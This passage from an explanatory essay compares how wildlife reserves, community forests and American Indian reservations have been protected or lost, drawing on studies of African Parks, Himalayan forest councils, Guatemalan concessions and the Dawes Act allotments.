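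The shortage of wildlife rangers is similar. Africa has about 65,000 and needs more than 345,000, according to conservation groups cited in Capital FM's *Wildlife Ranger Challenge kicks off with fresh push* (2026).

Estimates of need deserve some caution, because many come from organizations that raise money for parks. The lowest of the three lion figures also reflects what African Parks spends, which may be more than the minimum. A group of parks shared by Benin, Burkina Faso and Niger had a budget of $197 per square kilometer when researchers assessed it for *The Lion in West Africa Is Critically Endangered*. Yet it was the only one in the region where wildlife was stable or increasing, among those with data on lions' main prey. It was also the best funded, and six of the 12 parks assessed had no management budget. More money seems to help even when the budget stays well below the supposed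 minimum, although the researchers doubted that this success would last without a larger budget.

### Why small reserves cost more to guard

A figure per square kilometer can also mislead because smaller reserves have more border for their size. A circular reserve with area A has a border of

2 × √(πA)

A circular reserve of 1,000 square kilometers has about 112 kilometers of border. One of 100 square kilometers has about 35.4, so ten of them have about 354. Replacing one circular reserve with n equal circular reserves of the same total area multiplies the total border by √n.

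Suppose patrolling the interior costs $100 per square kilometer a year and guarding the border costs $1,000 per kilometer. The single large reserve then costs $212,000 a year, and the ten small ones cost $454,000 for the same area. If poachers on foot rarely go more than five kilometers in, about 518 square kilometers of the large reserve are beyond their usual reach, compared with about 13 in the ten small reserves combined.

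These costs rise even if a single authority runs all ten. Dividing authority over one unbroken reserve adds no outer border, but the line between two jurisdictions can act as a border if rangers are not allowed to chase poachers across it.

Leader-Williams's advice to concentrate on small areas is consistent with this arithmetic because it assumes a fixed budget. If managers abandon nine-tenths of a large reserve and spend the same money on the rest, they have more than three times as much for each kilometer of border. That can save the animals in the part they keep, but only by giving up most of the land. If they instead spread the money over ten small reserves of that size, they have less than a third as much per kilometer as they had for the large reserve.

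Real reserves have irregular shapes, and a boundary along a cliff needs less guarding than one along a road. Separate reserves also give some protection against disaster, since one epidemic or raid is less likely to wipe out the animals in all of them.

### When American aid stopped

Many parks paid for rangers with money from abroad. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) gave $375.4 million to biodiversity projects worldwide in 2023, according to Mongabay's *Across the world, conservation projects reel after abrupt U.S. funding cuts* (2025). That is almost as much as all 282 lion reserves together received from all sources in 2015, though USAID's money also paid for work such as restoring habitats.

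President Trump froze foreign aid on the day he took office in January 2025, and USAID closed that July. According to an analysis of leaked files in *The struggle to protect wildlife around the world* (Ferris), the canceled biodiversity grants in Africa were worth more than $300 million over several years. Other American agencies also cut grants. In Zambia, a charity that supports government rangers in Lower Zambezi National Park lost $900,000 in expected funding from the US Fish and Wildlife Service over four years, and it reduced its patrols. The park covers more than 1,000 square miles, so the loss is less than $90 per square kilometer a year, but that is a large amount when the typical reserve has about $200. In Kenya, an association that oversees 25 wildlife areas on Maasai land lost a grant that made up 72 percent of its budget.

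In Liberia, the cuts ended pay for local forest guards, including up to 80 who had worked for the country's oldest conservation group. In bioGraphic's *The Future of Conservation Without U.S. Aid*, one guard who used to hunt illegally says that without wages they would have to go back to what they did before. Cutting patrol funding can therefore add poachers as well as remove guards.

Other donors filled some of the gaps. The Liberian patrols restarted in August 2025 with short-term funding from an American charity. In South Africa, the Endangered Wildlife Trust lost about $1.2 million and canceled projects to combat rhino poaching, but other donors helped it avoid immediate layoffs. A year after the freeze, bioGraphic reported that it was too soon to measure the effect on poaching.

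Even a temporary funding gap could do lasting harm. The Revelator's *Rangers in the Red* warns that a few months without funding can let in poachers, miners and loggers. Black rhino populations grow by at most 7 to 11 percent a year. A population that lost 63 percent in one year, the average rate in Luangwa, would need roughly 10 to 15 years to recover, even if nobody killed another rhino. Animals that breed this slowly may be better protected by a modest but reliable budget than by a larger one that is sometimes interrupted.

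### Handing parks to African Parks

African Parks offers governments longer agreements, which last 20 years on average and give the organization full control over a park's staff, income and security, though either side can withdraw. By 2022 it ran 22 reserves covering more than 200,000 square kilometers. It hires heavily armed rangers, buys aircraft and often reintroduces animals that had disappeared from the area. It also pays for nearby schools and clinics.

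In *Private management of African protected areas improves wildlife and tourism outcomes*, Denny, Englander and Hunnicutt (2024) compared these 22 reserves with 123 that governments still ran. They chose the 123 from African Parks' list of places it might like to manage in future. All were large, with little farming and room for big mammals.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the transferred parks with the change in the others. Suppose the poaching rate fell from 60 to 50 percent in the transferred parks while it rose from 40 to 45 percent in the others. The estimated effect would be a fall of 15 points, which is the 10-point drop plus the 5-point rise that the transferred parks avoided. Because governments handed over parks in different years, Denny and colleagues could also follow each group from five years before its transfer to ten years after.

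| Outcome | Estimated effect of African Parks | Compared with the average government-run reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant poaching rate | −15.3 points | 35% lower |
| Bird abundance | — | 37% higher |
| Chance that anyone logs a wildlife sighting on the website iNaturalist in a year | +21.5 points | 47% higher |
| Chance that anyone logs a bird sighting on the website eBird in a year | +19 points | 37% higher |
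| Chance of any violence against civilians in a year, inside the reserve or within 25 km | +7.7 points | 47% higher |
| Battles, protests and riots | No clear effect | — |

Data from the sightings websites serve as a proxy for tourism because most parks lack good visitor counts. The data suggest that more parks had at least some visitors, but they do not show how many came or who earned money from the visits. Household wealth near the transferred parks also rose, but it had been rising before the transfer, so African Parks may not have caused the increase.

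The estimates depend on the assumption that both groups of parks would have followed similar paths without the transfers. But governments tended to hand over parks with more poaching, fewer birds and more armed conflict, and poaching in those parks was already getting worse. Denny and colleagues argue that it would probably have kept rising, in which case their estimate is too low. That is plausible, but a surge in poaching can also end when the easiest elephants to kill are gone, and some parks might have improved without a transfer.

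The study also can't separate the effect of better management from the effect of more money. The $978 budget figure came from African Parks, while the typical lion reserve had $200, and a government agency with five times its usual budget might reduce poaching too. The two effects are hard to separate in practice, since donors may give to African Parks because they trust it more than they trust a ministry. In surveys of park managers, scores for monitoring and enforcement rose sharply after a transfer. Scores for resources also rose, but there was too little data to be confident of that increase.

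The increase in violence against civilians is less certain than the fall in poaching. The chance of at least one violent incident rose, but the number of incidents did not clearly change. In a typical year, about 16 in 100 government-run reserves had such violence in or around them, and the estimate implies about 24 in 100 under African Parks. Denny and colleagues think parks in war zones account for most of the difference, including Garamba in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Pendjari in Benin. Armed groups that can no longer make money from ivory or other resources in a park may rob villagers instead. If so, strong enforcement protected the reserve partly by shifting harm to people living nearby.

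### Abuses at Odzala

Guards endangered some residents. Odzala-Kokoua National Park, in the Republic of Congo, covers about 13,500 square kilometers, and African Parks has run it since around 2010. About 30,000 people live in and around it, including the Baka, an Indigenous people who have long hunted and gathered in its forests. In January 2024 a British newspaper published accounts of guards beating, torturing and raping Baka who entered the forest.

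Mongabay's *African Parks vows to investigate allegations of abuse at Congolese park* (2024) notes that the Rainforest Foundation UK published testimony about brutality by rangers in 2016. Yet African Parks said it had first learned of such allegations in 2023. One critic told Mongabay that anyone who spent half a day in the area would hear about the abuse.

African Parks hired a London law firm, Omnia Strategy, to investigate the previous 15 years. In May 2025 it acknowledged that guards had committed human rights abuses in some incidents and that its systems had been inadequate, especially in its early years at Odzala (African Parks, 2025). It did not release the full findings, according to Mongabay's *African Parks acknowledges abuse by park staff in Congo* (2025). The Rainforest Foundation UK (2025) called the acknowledgment long overdue.

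African Parks promised to train more investigators, work with Congolese human rights groups, review residents' access to the forest and develop a way to compensate or otherwise help victims. It also set up a panel of African judges and human rights specialists to oversee investigations of serious complaints. Its *Conservation Built on Human Rights* promises annual independent audits for three years. These changes could make abuse harder to hide, but the panel reports to the organization's board, which also decided how much of Omnia's investigation the public would see. Odzala's management was short of senior staff for much of this period and took nearly two years to fill the last of its key posts, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville* (2026).

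The park's rules let residents live, hunt and fish by traditional methods in an outer zone covering 10 percent of the park, and harvest some things under tighter limits in another 25 percent. In the remaining 65 percent, they need case-by-case permission. Guards decide in the field who has broken these rules, so a resident without a safe way to complain may avoid even the forest they are legally allowed to use.

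Government rangers might not have treated the Baka better. African Parks notes that the Republic of Congo ranks 122nd of 142 countries in the World Justice Project's rule of law index. But voters can at least try to replace a government, while a charity's board answers mainly to its donors and to the state that gave it the park. The surveys of park managers are weak evidence of the same problem. Scores for involving others in decisions fell after transfers to African Parks, though the fall was well within the margin of error.

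### Who can end the arrangement

A host government can take a park back as quickly as a donor can stop paying. In April 2025 Chad's environment minister signed a renewed agreement with African Parks, which had worked in the country since 2010. On October 6 the same minister told the organization that Chad was ending both of its mandates, for the Ennedi reserve and the parks around Zakouma. He complained of more poaching, too little investment and a "disrespectful attitude toward the government," as WTOP's *Charity linked to Prince Harry loses mandate to manage wildlife reserves* (2025) reports.

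Eleven days later Chad restored the partnership. African Parks would keep financing and helping to manage the reserves while the two sides negotiated new agreements (ATTA, *Chad restores partnership with African Parks*, 2025). Chad may have reversed its decision partly because it would otherwise have had to find another way to pay the rangers. African Parks has itself withdrawn from three reserves after a short time to use its resources elsewhere.

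Tourism can make a park less dependent on donors. Akagera National Park in Rwanda, which African Parks manages with the government, was earning more than $2.5 million a year from visitors by 2020, according to the World Bank's *Collaborative management partnerships*. The park covers about 1,100 square kilometers, so it was earning more than $2,000 per square kilometer, roughly the highest estimate of what a lion reserve needs. But few parks are as safe or as easy to reach, and tourists can disappear faster than donors, as they did in the 2020 pandemic.

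Tourist income does not give residents control over the guards. Denny and colleagues suggest ranger units that answer to local communities, which might also cost less, because residents already know the land and who belongs there. But residents need a reason to help. In the Luangwa Valley, the colonial government evicted people from the land that became the parks, and most of the later income from wildlife went to the central government and private companies. Most of the poachers came from outside the valley, and residents had little to gain by reporting them.

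## Community forests in Bolivia, Guatemala and the Himalaya

Villagers with lasting rights to a forest have more reason to protect it than residents of the Luangwa Valley had to protect its wildlife. In the Indian Himalaya, village councils have kept forests about as dense as the government has, for far less money. Areas under local governments in Bolivia lost less forest than similar areas in Peru, but only where forest users regularly dealt with local officials. In Guatemala, some community-run forests lost almost no tree cover in 14 years, while several national parks in the same reserve lost a great deal. These are among the best examples of local authority working, but when reviewers pool studies of land rights and community management, the average effect on forest loss is close to zero.

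In most of these forests, unlike in strict reserves, residents may gather firewood, graze animals and sometimes sell timber. Success therefore means that the forest survives this use.

### Ostrom's conditions

Households that share a forest may overuse it even if all of them want it to last. Somanathan, Prabhakar and Mehta (2005), in *Does Decentralization Work?*, describe this with a simple model. The harvest H depends on the total days of work X that people put in, and each of n households gets a share in proportion to its own work. If a day's work could earn w elsewhere, identical households keep adding days until

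(1 − 1/n) × (H/X) + (1/n) × H′ = w

Here H/X is the average harvest per day of work, and H′ is the amount that one more day adds to the total. A household harvesting alone considers only H′. When many households harvest, each responds mainly to the average, because an extra day's work mostly reduces what the others can collect.

Suppose the first person in the forest can collect 100 kilograms of firewood a day, and each day that anybody works there lowers the average by a quarter of a kilogram. A day's work elsewhere earns the equivalent of 60 kilograms. A single household would work 80 days and collect 6,400 kilograms, 1,600 more than it could have earned elsewhere. Fifty households acting separately would work a total of 157 days and collect about 9,500 kilograms, only about 120 more than they could have earned elsewhere. Indonesia's districts allowed too much logging for much the same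 reason.

Some communities avoid this outcome. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, compared arrangements for sharing pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she proposed eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet.

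| Condition | What it means for a village forest |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows where the forest ends and who may use it |
| Rules that fit the place | Limits on cutting suit the local trees and seasons, and people who take more also contribute more |
| A say for users | Most people who must obey the rules can help change them |
| Monitoring | Guards are users themselves or answer to the users |
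| Graduated penalties | A first offense brings a small fine, and repeat offenses bring larger ones |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Neighbors can resolve a quarrel nearby, without a long court case |
| Outside recognition | The government accepts the users' right to make rules |
| Nested levels | In large forests, village bodies belong to wider ones that handle problems no village can solve alone |

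Graduated penalties contradict Becker's advice to save on patrols by setting high fines. Ostrom thought most users would follow the rules as long as they believed others did too. A small fine reminds the offender that somebody is watching and reassures everyone else, while a ruinous fine for one bundle of firewood would cause resentment.

Each of her cases involved at most about 15,000 people, who relied heavily on the resource and mainly had to restrain one another. The conditions are therefore less useful as a guide to keeping out a rich outsider.

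### Village councils in the Himalaya

In the nineteenth century, people in the central Himalaya regarded nearly all the forest as the property of one village or another. Between 1890 and 1920, the colonial government took over large areas for their timber. After mass protests, it lifted most limits on what villagers could take from state oak forests but gave no village control over these forests, and they deteriorated quickly. In 1930, the government began letting villages form elected councils, called van panchayats, to manage forests of their own.

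By 1998 more than a third of the region's villages had a council forest. Villagers elect five to nine council members by a show of hands every five years. The council limits harvests and fines people who break its rules. If someone refuses to pay, the council's only legal recourse is a costly appeal to the government or the courts, so councils rely mostly on social pressure.

Somanathan and colleagues used a 1998 satellite image to estimate crown cover, the share of the ground under tree crowns. They compared council forests with state forests using 276 pairs of strips on opposite sides of a shared boundary. Each strip was 50 meters wide and began 75 meters from the boundary, so population and distance to roads barely differed within a pair.

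Slope direction did differ, because officials had tended to put north-facing slopes, which stay moister and grow denser forest, on the state's side. The table shows how the results change after adjusting for this and for smaller differences, and includes a comparison with unmanaged village land.

| Crown cover in council forests compared with | Broadleaved forest | Pine forest |
|---|---|---|
| State forest across the boundary, unadjusted | −5.4 points | −5.3 points |
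| State forest across the boundary, adjusted | +1.2 (not significant) | −2.4 (not significant) |
| Similar state forest over a wider area | +0.5 to +1.8 (not significant) | +9.2 to +14.6 |
| Unmanaged land in the same village | +11.9 points | +2.4 (not significant) |

Councils therefore did about as well as the state. The margin of error in broadleaved forest allows for a difference of several points either way. The large advantage in pine shrinks and is no longer statistically significant without one valley that supplied about half the data.

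Somanathan and colleagues found that state forests were no thinner when they had more council forest nearby. They therefore saw no sign that villagers spare their own trees by taking wood from the state's, as forest officials sometimes argue.

Compared with leaving land unmanaged, council management helped broadleaved forest much more than pine. Villagers protected the forest better where they could expect to benefit from it. Oaks and other broadleaved trees give them fodder and manure, and they believe that oaks keep springs flowing in the dry season. Pines are mainly useful for timber, but the law bans villagers from selling it and requires a permit to fell a living tree even for their own use. Villagers also burn the floor of pine forests each spring to grow grass for cattle.

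The clearest difference was in cost. In 2002–03 the councils spent at most about a tenth as much per hectare as the state. They spent most of their money on watchmen, whom about 70 percent of councils employed for at least part of the year. Counting villagers' unpaid patrols at a watchman's wage would have changed the ratio only slightly. State spending had risen sharply in the preceding years, but it had been several times the councils' for decades. Somanathan and colleagues calculated that putting councils in charge of the state forests would save roughly the value of all the firewood those forests produced.

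The state can still weaken the councils. In the late 1990s it created many council forests on paper without villagers' informed consent, and in 2001 it gave forest officials more power over the councils. A forest official quoted in Pioneer Edge's *10-year Rs 628 crore project to be implemented in Van Panchayats* counts 11,217 councils with about 4,500 square kilometers of forest, an average of about 40 hectares each. That total may include some councils that exist mainly on paper.

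*A step back by Uttarakhand*, in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, credits reforms between 2020 and 2022 with raising compliance on council elections from 6 to 69 percent, but says state policy has since gone backward. The magazine's *Uttarakhand's van panchayats survived the British* describes villagers in Chokhuta still pruning and clearing their 133-hectare forest in 2024, while a court was criticizing the state for ignoring illegal felling.

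### Local governments in Bolivia and Peru

A Himalayan council is made up of people who use the forest. Many decentralization laws instead give power to local governments, whose officials may never visit the forest. Wright, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralization can help reduce deforestation when user groups engage with local government*, tested whether such laws reduce deforestation.

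In 1994 Bolivia gave its municipalities 20 percent of national tax revenue, and in 1996 it gave them the power to monitor logging and enforce rules on clearing. Peru's national agencies kept control of forests throughout the study. In 2001 and 2008, Wright and colleagues surveyed mayors, forestry officials and community leaders in 100 municipalities in each country. They had satellite estimates of forest change for all 100 Bolivian municipalities but only 35 of the Peruvian ones.

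The study matched municipalities on earlier deforestation, steepness, roads, population, budget and area, and dropped those without a good match. It assumed that Bolivia's law took several years to have an effect, so it treated the country's municipalities as centralized in 2001 and decentralized in 2008. Counting them as decentralized in both years did not change the direction or significance of the main result.

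Decentralized municipalities lost significantly less forest. Wright and colleagues put the effect at 2.6 percent less forest lost per year, but it is unclear whether this is a share of the forest or of the loss. The first would be implausibly large, since even Guatemala was losing only about 1.4 percent of its forest a year, and the second would be tiny. The direction of the effect is therefore more informative than this figure.

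The benefit also depended on how engaged forest users were. The survey asked how often community organizations gave municipal officials their opinions on forestry, on a scale from "never" to "very frequently." Decentralization significantly reduced forest loss where they did so often, but had no significant effect where they rarely did. Only 26 of the 100 Bolivian municipalities had high engagement in 2008, so most lacked the condition that seemed to make the reform work.

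Wright and colleagues also had data on four of Ostrom's conditions. Bolivian municipalities with active users were more likely to monitor the forest, intervene in disputes and employ technically trained staff. They also made more agreements with neighboring municipalities, though the evidence for this was weaker.

In Peru, more contact between forest users and officials was associated with more forest loss. Municipalities had money and a mandate to support farming but no mandate to protect forests, so Wright and colleagues suggest that residents were asking for help that led to clearing. Officials who listen to residents will protect a forest only if the residents want it protected and the officials have the power to protect it.

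The comparison involves only two countries, and matching municipalities cannot remove every difference in national politics or markets. Engagement was also not assigned at random, so communities that lobbied for their forests might have protected them better under any law. Wright and colleagues note that Peru had the lower national deforestation rate, which makes it less likely that Bolivia simply faced less pressure. They also warn that the most active groups may be privileged ones pursuing their own interests.

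### Concessions and parks in Guatemala

The Maya Biosphere Reserve covers about 21,000 square kilometers of northern Guatemala, and about 180,000 people live there. When the government created it in 1990, residents protested that they were losing access to the forest. Officials eventually offered community organizations 25-year concessions, contracts for the exclusive right to harvest timber and other products. Holders had to earn and keep certification from the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for logging. Twelve community groups and two private companies received concessions between 1994 and 2002.

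*Deforestation Trends in the Maya Biosphere Reserve, Guatemala 2000-2013* (Hodgdon, Hughell and colleagues, 2015) measured forest loss in each part of the reserve. The second column of figures covers the worst years, when ranchers cleared large areas.

| Type of land | Forest lost per year, 2000–2013 | Forest lost per year, 2007–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict parks without residents | 0.0% | 0.0% |
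| Strict parks with residents | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Company concessions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Community concessions whose members live elsewhere | 0.0% | −0.1% (a slight gain) |
| Community concessions with villages over 50 years old | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Community concessions with recent settlers | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Other multiple-use land without residents | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Other multiple-use land with residents | 2.2% | 2.9% |
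| Buffer zone, where the law allows farming | 5.5% | 7.4% |

The strongest evidence for community control comes from the two old villages, whose residents lived in the forest and kept nearly all of it standing. But land without residents also stayed intact, whether it was a park, a concession or neither. The two companies protected forest as well as the communities did, so exclusive rights and outside inspection may matter more than who holds the concession.

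Location also complicates the comparison. The strict parks lie mostly around the reserve's edges, and the western ones are near the Mexican border, where they have attracted oil exploration, illegal settlers and drug traffickers' airstrips. The concessions are mostly in the middle. *Strict versus Mixed Use Protected Areas* (Blackman 2015) adjusted for such differences using data from 2001 to 2006, and still found that the multiple-use zone had done better than the strict parks because of its concessions. But the benefit was smaller and less even than a simple comparison suggested.

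Strict protection could also work where ranches were advancing. Hodgdon and colleagues report that the parks that held out there had invested heavily in patrols and access control.

Four concessions went to communities of recent migrants who lived mainly by farming and raising cattle. By 2015 the government had canceled two of them, San Miguel and La Colorada, and suspended the management plan of a third, La Pasadita. Forest clearing in the four concessions peaked between 2007 and 2010, then fell close to zero by 2013, largely because the state intervened with help from outside organizations.

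These failures are easy to miss in later reports. CIFOR-ICRAF, an international forestry research center, reports deforestation close to zero in "active community concessions," which excludes canceled ones. Rainforest Alliance's *Community* claims a near-zero rate for 20 years, but the organization works with the concessions and has an interest in their success. Hodgdon and colleagues also mostly worked for groups that support the concessions.

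A concession with a high rate of forest loss may still have prevented some clearing. *Thirty years of community forest management in the maya biosphere reserve* (Ureta Cifuentes, Zamora Mejía and colleagues, 2025) summarizes estimates by Fortmann, Sohngen and Southgate of how much clearing each type of concession prevented. The totals were 8,548 hectares in the long-settled concessions, 8,348 in those without residents and 4,955 in the recently settled ones. The recently settled group was much smaller, so its total was the largest share of its land, at about 7 percent, compared with 6 percent for the long-settled concessions and 4 percent for those without residents. Some of that clearing moved to unmanaged forest nearby, so the net reduction was smaller.

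Members had good financial reason to protect the forest. Ureta Cifuentes and colleagues cite estimates that the concessions raised annual incomes by $1,000 in resident communities and $2,335 in nonresident ones. Besides timber, members sell ornamental palm leaves, which they can harvest all year.

The concessions also had a lot of outside help. USAID alone had probably spent more than $50 million on the reserve by 2015, or at least $95 per square kilometer a year. That is nearly half the typical African lion reserve's budget per square kilometer, so the low costs of the Himalayan councils may not carry over to places with richer and more dangerous intruders. By one estimate, 60 to 75 percent of the ranching in the Guatemalan reserve may have links to drug trafficking. The Tico Times' *Reclaiming Guatemala's Maya Biosphere* (2023) describes a resident using a machete to clear pasture grass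 from land that illegal ranchers had deforested.

Respectable investors have also repeatedly proposed, since about 2000, a large archaeological and tourism park that would have taken land from at least five concessions. The government nearly approved it in 2002 and rejected it in 2005, but versions of the plan have returned since. The communities have had to defend their rights each time because they hold fixed-term contracts rather than title to the land.

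### What the reviews found

These three cases attracted researchers partly because they looked promising. Reviews that search for every good study give a less encouraging picture.

Samii, Lisiecki and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Decentralized Forest Management (DFM) on Deforestation and Poverty*, found few studies that met their standards, none of them a randomized experiment. Only those from India and Bolivia measured changes in forest cover. The estimated reduction in forest loss was 0.026 percentage points a year in India, which was indistinguishable from zero, and 0.80 points a year in Bolivia, with a range of 0.41 to 1.19. The Bolivian reduction would save about 8 percent of a forest over a decade.

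Samii and colleagues concluded that decentralized management reduces deforestation but found little reason to expect it to reduce poverty too. In Uganda, one form of it seemed to lower the incomes of the poorest quarter of households by about 10 percent, though the estimate's margin of error narrowly included no effect.

*Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025) is a newer review published by the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries. It combined eight estimates of how land tenure reforms affect yearly deforestation. It made the estimates comparable by dividing the difference in deforestation between places with and without a reform by the usual variation among places. The average was −0.03, with a range of −0.16 to 0.11, where a negative number means less deforestation. The reforms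 therefore had no clear effect on average.

That average covers very different policies, including individual land titles, Indigenous territories and agreements to manage a forest jointly with the state. Three of the eight studies carry 90 percent of the weight, so the result depends heavily on the reforms those three examined.

Doswald and colleagues think participatory management and communal rights work better than land titles alone. In Ecuador, titles with conservation conditions reduced deforestation by about 34 percent compared with untitled land, while titles without conditions had no significant effect. But the statistical test of why results differed used six explanatory variables with only eight studies, which is far too few, and none was significant.

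Income from a forest does not always help protect it. In Madagascar, community management reduced deforestation only where it banned commercial use, the opposite of what Guatemala's concessions might suggest. Guatemala's loggers had certified plans, inspectors and support from donors. A community without these may be safer banning commercial use.

Measuring tree cover can also miss other effects. *The effects of the Nepal community forestry program on biodiversity conservation* finds that community management in Nepal was associated with more biodiversity but perhaps less stored carbon, and that the results varied by region and altitude.

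### Why villages and districts behave differently

More local authorities do not always mean more logging. Uttarakhand has thousands of forest councils, far more than Indonesia has districts, yet its forests are not in ruins. Indonesia's districts competed to sell timber to the same mills, while the councils mostly manage firewood, fodder and leaves for their own households, so an extra council does not give a logging company another seller to approach.

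The people deciding also bear different shares of the damage. Suppose clearing a hectare brings whoever controls it a gain of π and causes a total loss of L, of which the decision-maker bears a share s. Clearing is worthwhile for the decision-maker when

π > s × L

Suppose clearing a forest would earn the decision-maker $400 but destroy $1,000 worth of firewood, fodder, clean water and other benefits. A district official who bears 5 percent of the loss would lose $50 and permit the clearing, but a village that bears 60 percent would lose $600 and refuse. A single household in that village might bear only 1 percent, or $10, so the village still needs rules and guards to restrain its members.

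Bolivia's municipalities were local governments, like Indonesia's districts, and their officials did not necessarily depend on the forest. Forest users who met with them often could punish neglect at the next election. Indonesian officials also seemed to control fires better when elections were near. Differences in this pressure may explain why decentralization helped in some Bolivian municipalities and made no difference in others.

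Giving local governments more power can reduce the power of local users. Nepal created new provincial and local governments between 2015 and 2017, and *Access to Assets and Influence* reports concerns that they could weaken community-led management of protected areas.

The most local level of government is not always the best one for forests. *Can indigenous political representation improve forest conservation?* compares Indian villages from 2009 to 2019. Relative to villages with no reserved seats, those with seats reserved for Indigenous representatives only in the state assembly were more likely to gain forest, while those with reserved seats only on the village council were less likely to.

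Local users also have less reason to refuse to sell as the price of their land rises. If an outsider offered $4,000 for the hectare in the example, even a village that bore the entire $1,000 loss would gain by selling. The Himalayan councils and Guatemala's communities did not face quite that choice, because the councils could not legally sell their timber and the communities did not own the land. Their forests may have lasted partly because the people protecting them were not free to sell.

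## American Indian reservations: what happened when land became saleable

Native American landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million by 1934, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's page *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. Between those years, the US government divided many reservations into family plots and made much of the land saleable.

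An American Indian reservation is land that the United States recognizes as belonging to a tribe. Although reservations are not conservation areas, they matter here because they show that a territory kept for people can be lost through lawful sale, without any encroachment. But sales by Native owners explain at most a third of the loss, since the government opened most of the lost land to settlers. Families who never gained the right to sell generally kept their land, but they often could not borrow against it or agree on how to use it.

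### How allotment worked

Most tribes regarded their land as belonging to the whole tribe. The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, let the president divide a reservation into individual plots, called allotments. Heads of household received 160 acres, and single adults and orphans received 80. For 25 years the government would hold the legal title in trust, so recipients could use the land but not sell it, and nobody could tax it. After that, they would get full title, known as fee simple. They could then sell or mortgage the plot, but they could also lose it over unpaid taxes.

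The government declared the land left over after allotment "surplus." If 500 families on a 300,000-acre reservation each received 160 acres, their plots took up 80,000 acres and the other 220,000 could go to settlers.

*Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) describes an alliance behind the act between reformers, who believed that private property would help Native Americans assimilate, and land speculators and western politicians, who wanted the land. The reformers put the trust period in the act to protect families from the speculators. Some supporters also wanted to end the tribes as political bodies. President Theodore Roosevelt called the act "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass."

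Congress soon weakened the trust period, as nativeland.info's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* describes. A 1902 law let heirs sell inherited plots. In 1906 Congress allowed the government to give full title early to anyone it judged "competent," and in 1907 it allowed people judged not competent to sell under supervision. Officials gave some families full title whether they wanted it or not.

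A federal agent on each reservation usually made these decisions. Dippel and colleagues found that some agents were much more willing than others to grant full title, so a family's right to sell depended partly on which agent it had.

Officials knew the usual results of granting full title. The superintendent of the Omaha reservation reported that 13 percent of people who received it used their land productively, and that about 80 percent had little or nothing to show for it. The losses were real, though he was judging people by the government's idea of good farming.

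### Where the land went

The table divides a total loss of 90 million acres by how the land was lost. The first four figures come from nativeland.info, and the fifth is the remainder.

| Route | Million acres |
|---|---|
| Surplus land that left the reservations | 38 |
| Surplus land opened to homesteaders inside reservations | 22 |
| Supervised sales of inherited plots | 2.4 |
| Other supervised sales of plots | 1.3 |
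| Remainder, probably mostly plots lost after the owner received full title | about 26 |

The figure for remaining land is approximate. The National Library of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus* puts the total loss at more than 86 million acres, which would reduce that figure to about 22 million. The total loss combines voluntary sales with land lost to lenders and tax collectors, and these totals do not show how much land was lost in each way.

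Surplus land made up about two-thirds of the loss. Taking it was closer to downsizing a park than to a market sale, because the federal government decided that tribes no longer needed the land. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* says that on many reservations officials classified the most productive land as surplus.

A single national authority therefore did most of the damage directly. It also gave thousands of families the power to let outsiders in, since an outsider who wanted part of a reservation could now buy land from any family with full title without persuading the tribe.

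### Why owners sell land the community needs

Suppose 100 families each own a plot worth $1,000 to them as a farm. Each plot that stays in the tribe also gives every family $10 in shared benefits, such as common grazing, a local school and a court that applies tribal law. An outsider offers $1,500 a plot.

A family that sells but stays nearby gains $500 on its plot and loses $10 in shared benefits, so it comes out $490 ahead. The other 99 families lose $990 between them. If all 100 sell, each gains $500 and loses $1,000. If the tribe owned all the plots together, it would bear the full $1,000 loss from each sale and refuse the $500 gain. A household that could profit from clearing a village forest has the same incentive as a family selling its own plot.

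Families that would have to move away after selling are more reluctant at first. Staying is worth $2,000 to them, half from the farm and half from the shared benefits, so they turn down an offer of $1,500. But each plot that leaves the tribe lowers that value by $10. Once 51 plots are gone, staying is worth $1,490, and the remaining 49 families do better by selling. Tax seizures and sales arranged by officials could push a reservation past this point, after which the remaining families might choose to sell.

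As with a village forest, a high enough price would tempt even people who own land in common, and here that is any price above $2,000 a plot. If buyers became far richer than owners, as they might in an AI economy, a community would need a rule against selling or a reason to refuse at any price.

Scattered sales can also do harm out of proportion to the acreage sold. The Department of the Interior's *Ten Years of Restoring Land and Building Trust* (2023) describes reservations where land owned by tribes, individuals and outsiders now alternates like squares on a checkerboard. This creates disputes over jurisdiction and makes it harder to build infrastructure or reach sacred sites.

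### The freeze of 1934

The Indian Reorganization Act (1934) banned any further division of reservations into individual plots and extended existing trusts on individual plots indefinitely. Tribes kept the land they still held in common, but plots with full title remained saleable.

The act left the government one way to release land from trust, by granting full title. An early draft would have abolished that power, but the clause was removed at a hearing, according to the Department of the Interior's *Wheeler-Howard Act* (1934), a legal memo written two months after the law passed. Between 1948 and 1957, when federal policy encouraged Native Americans to move to cities, officials approved almost every request for full title, and more than 2.5 million acres lost federal protection.

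Getting land back was much harder. In 1935 a federal board recommended spending $103 million to buy 25 million acres for Native Americans. Under pressure from white ranchers, Congress approved $5 million. The National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribes, estimates that only about 8 percent of the 90 million acres has returned to trust since 1934.

### What saleable title did for the land

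The freeze left saleable plots beside plots that almost nobody could sell, so Dippel and colleagues could compare the two to measure the restriction's effect. They matched historical title records with satellite images taken between 1974 and 2012. The latest version of the study covers about 91,000 parcels, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2023).

In an earlier version of the study, Dippel and colleagues found that crops covered 28 percent of the average saleable plot in 2012 but only 11 percent of the average trust plot. Much of this gap came from location, since lower, more fertile land had been more likely to gain full title. When they compared plots within the same two-by-two-mile square, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to about 4.5. In the latest version, they estimate that full title makes a plot 13 percent more likely to have buildings or other development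 and increases the land under cultivation by 35 percent.

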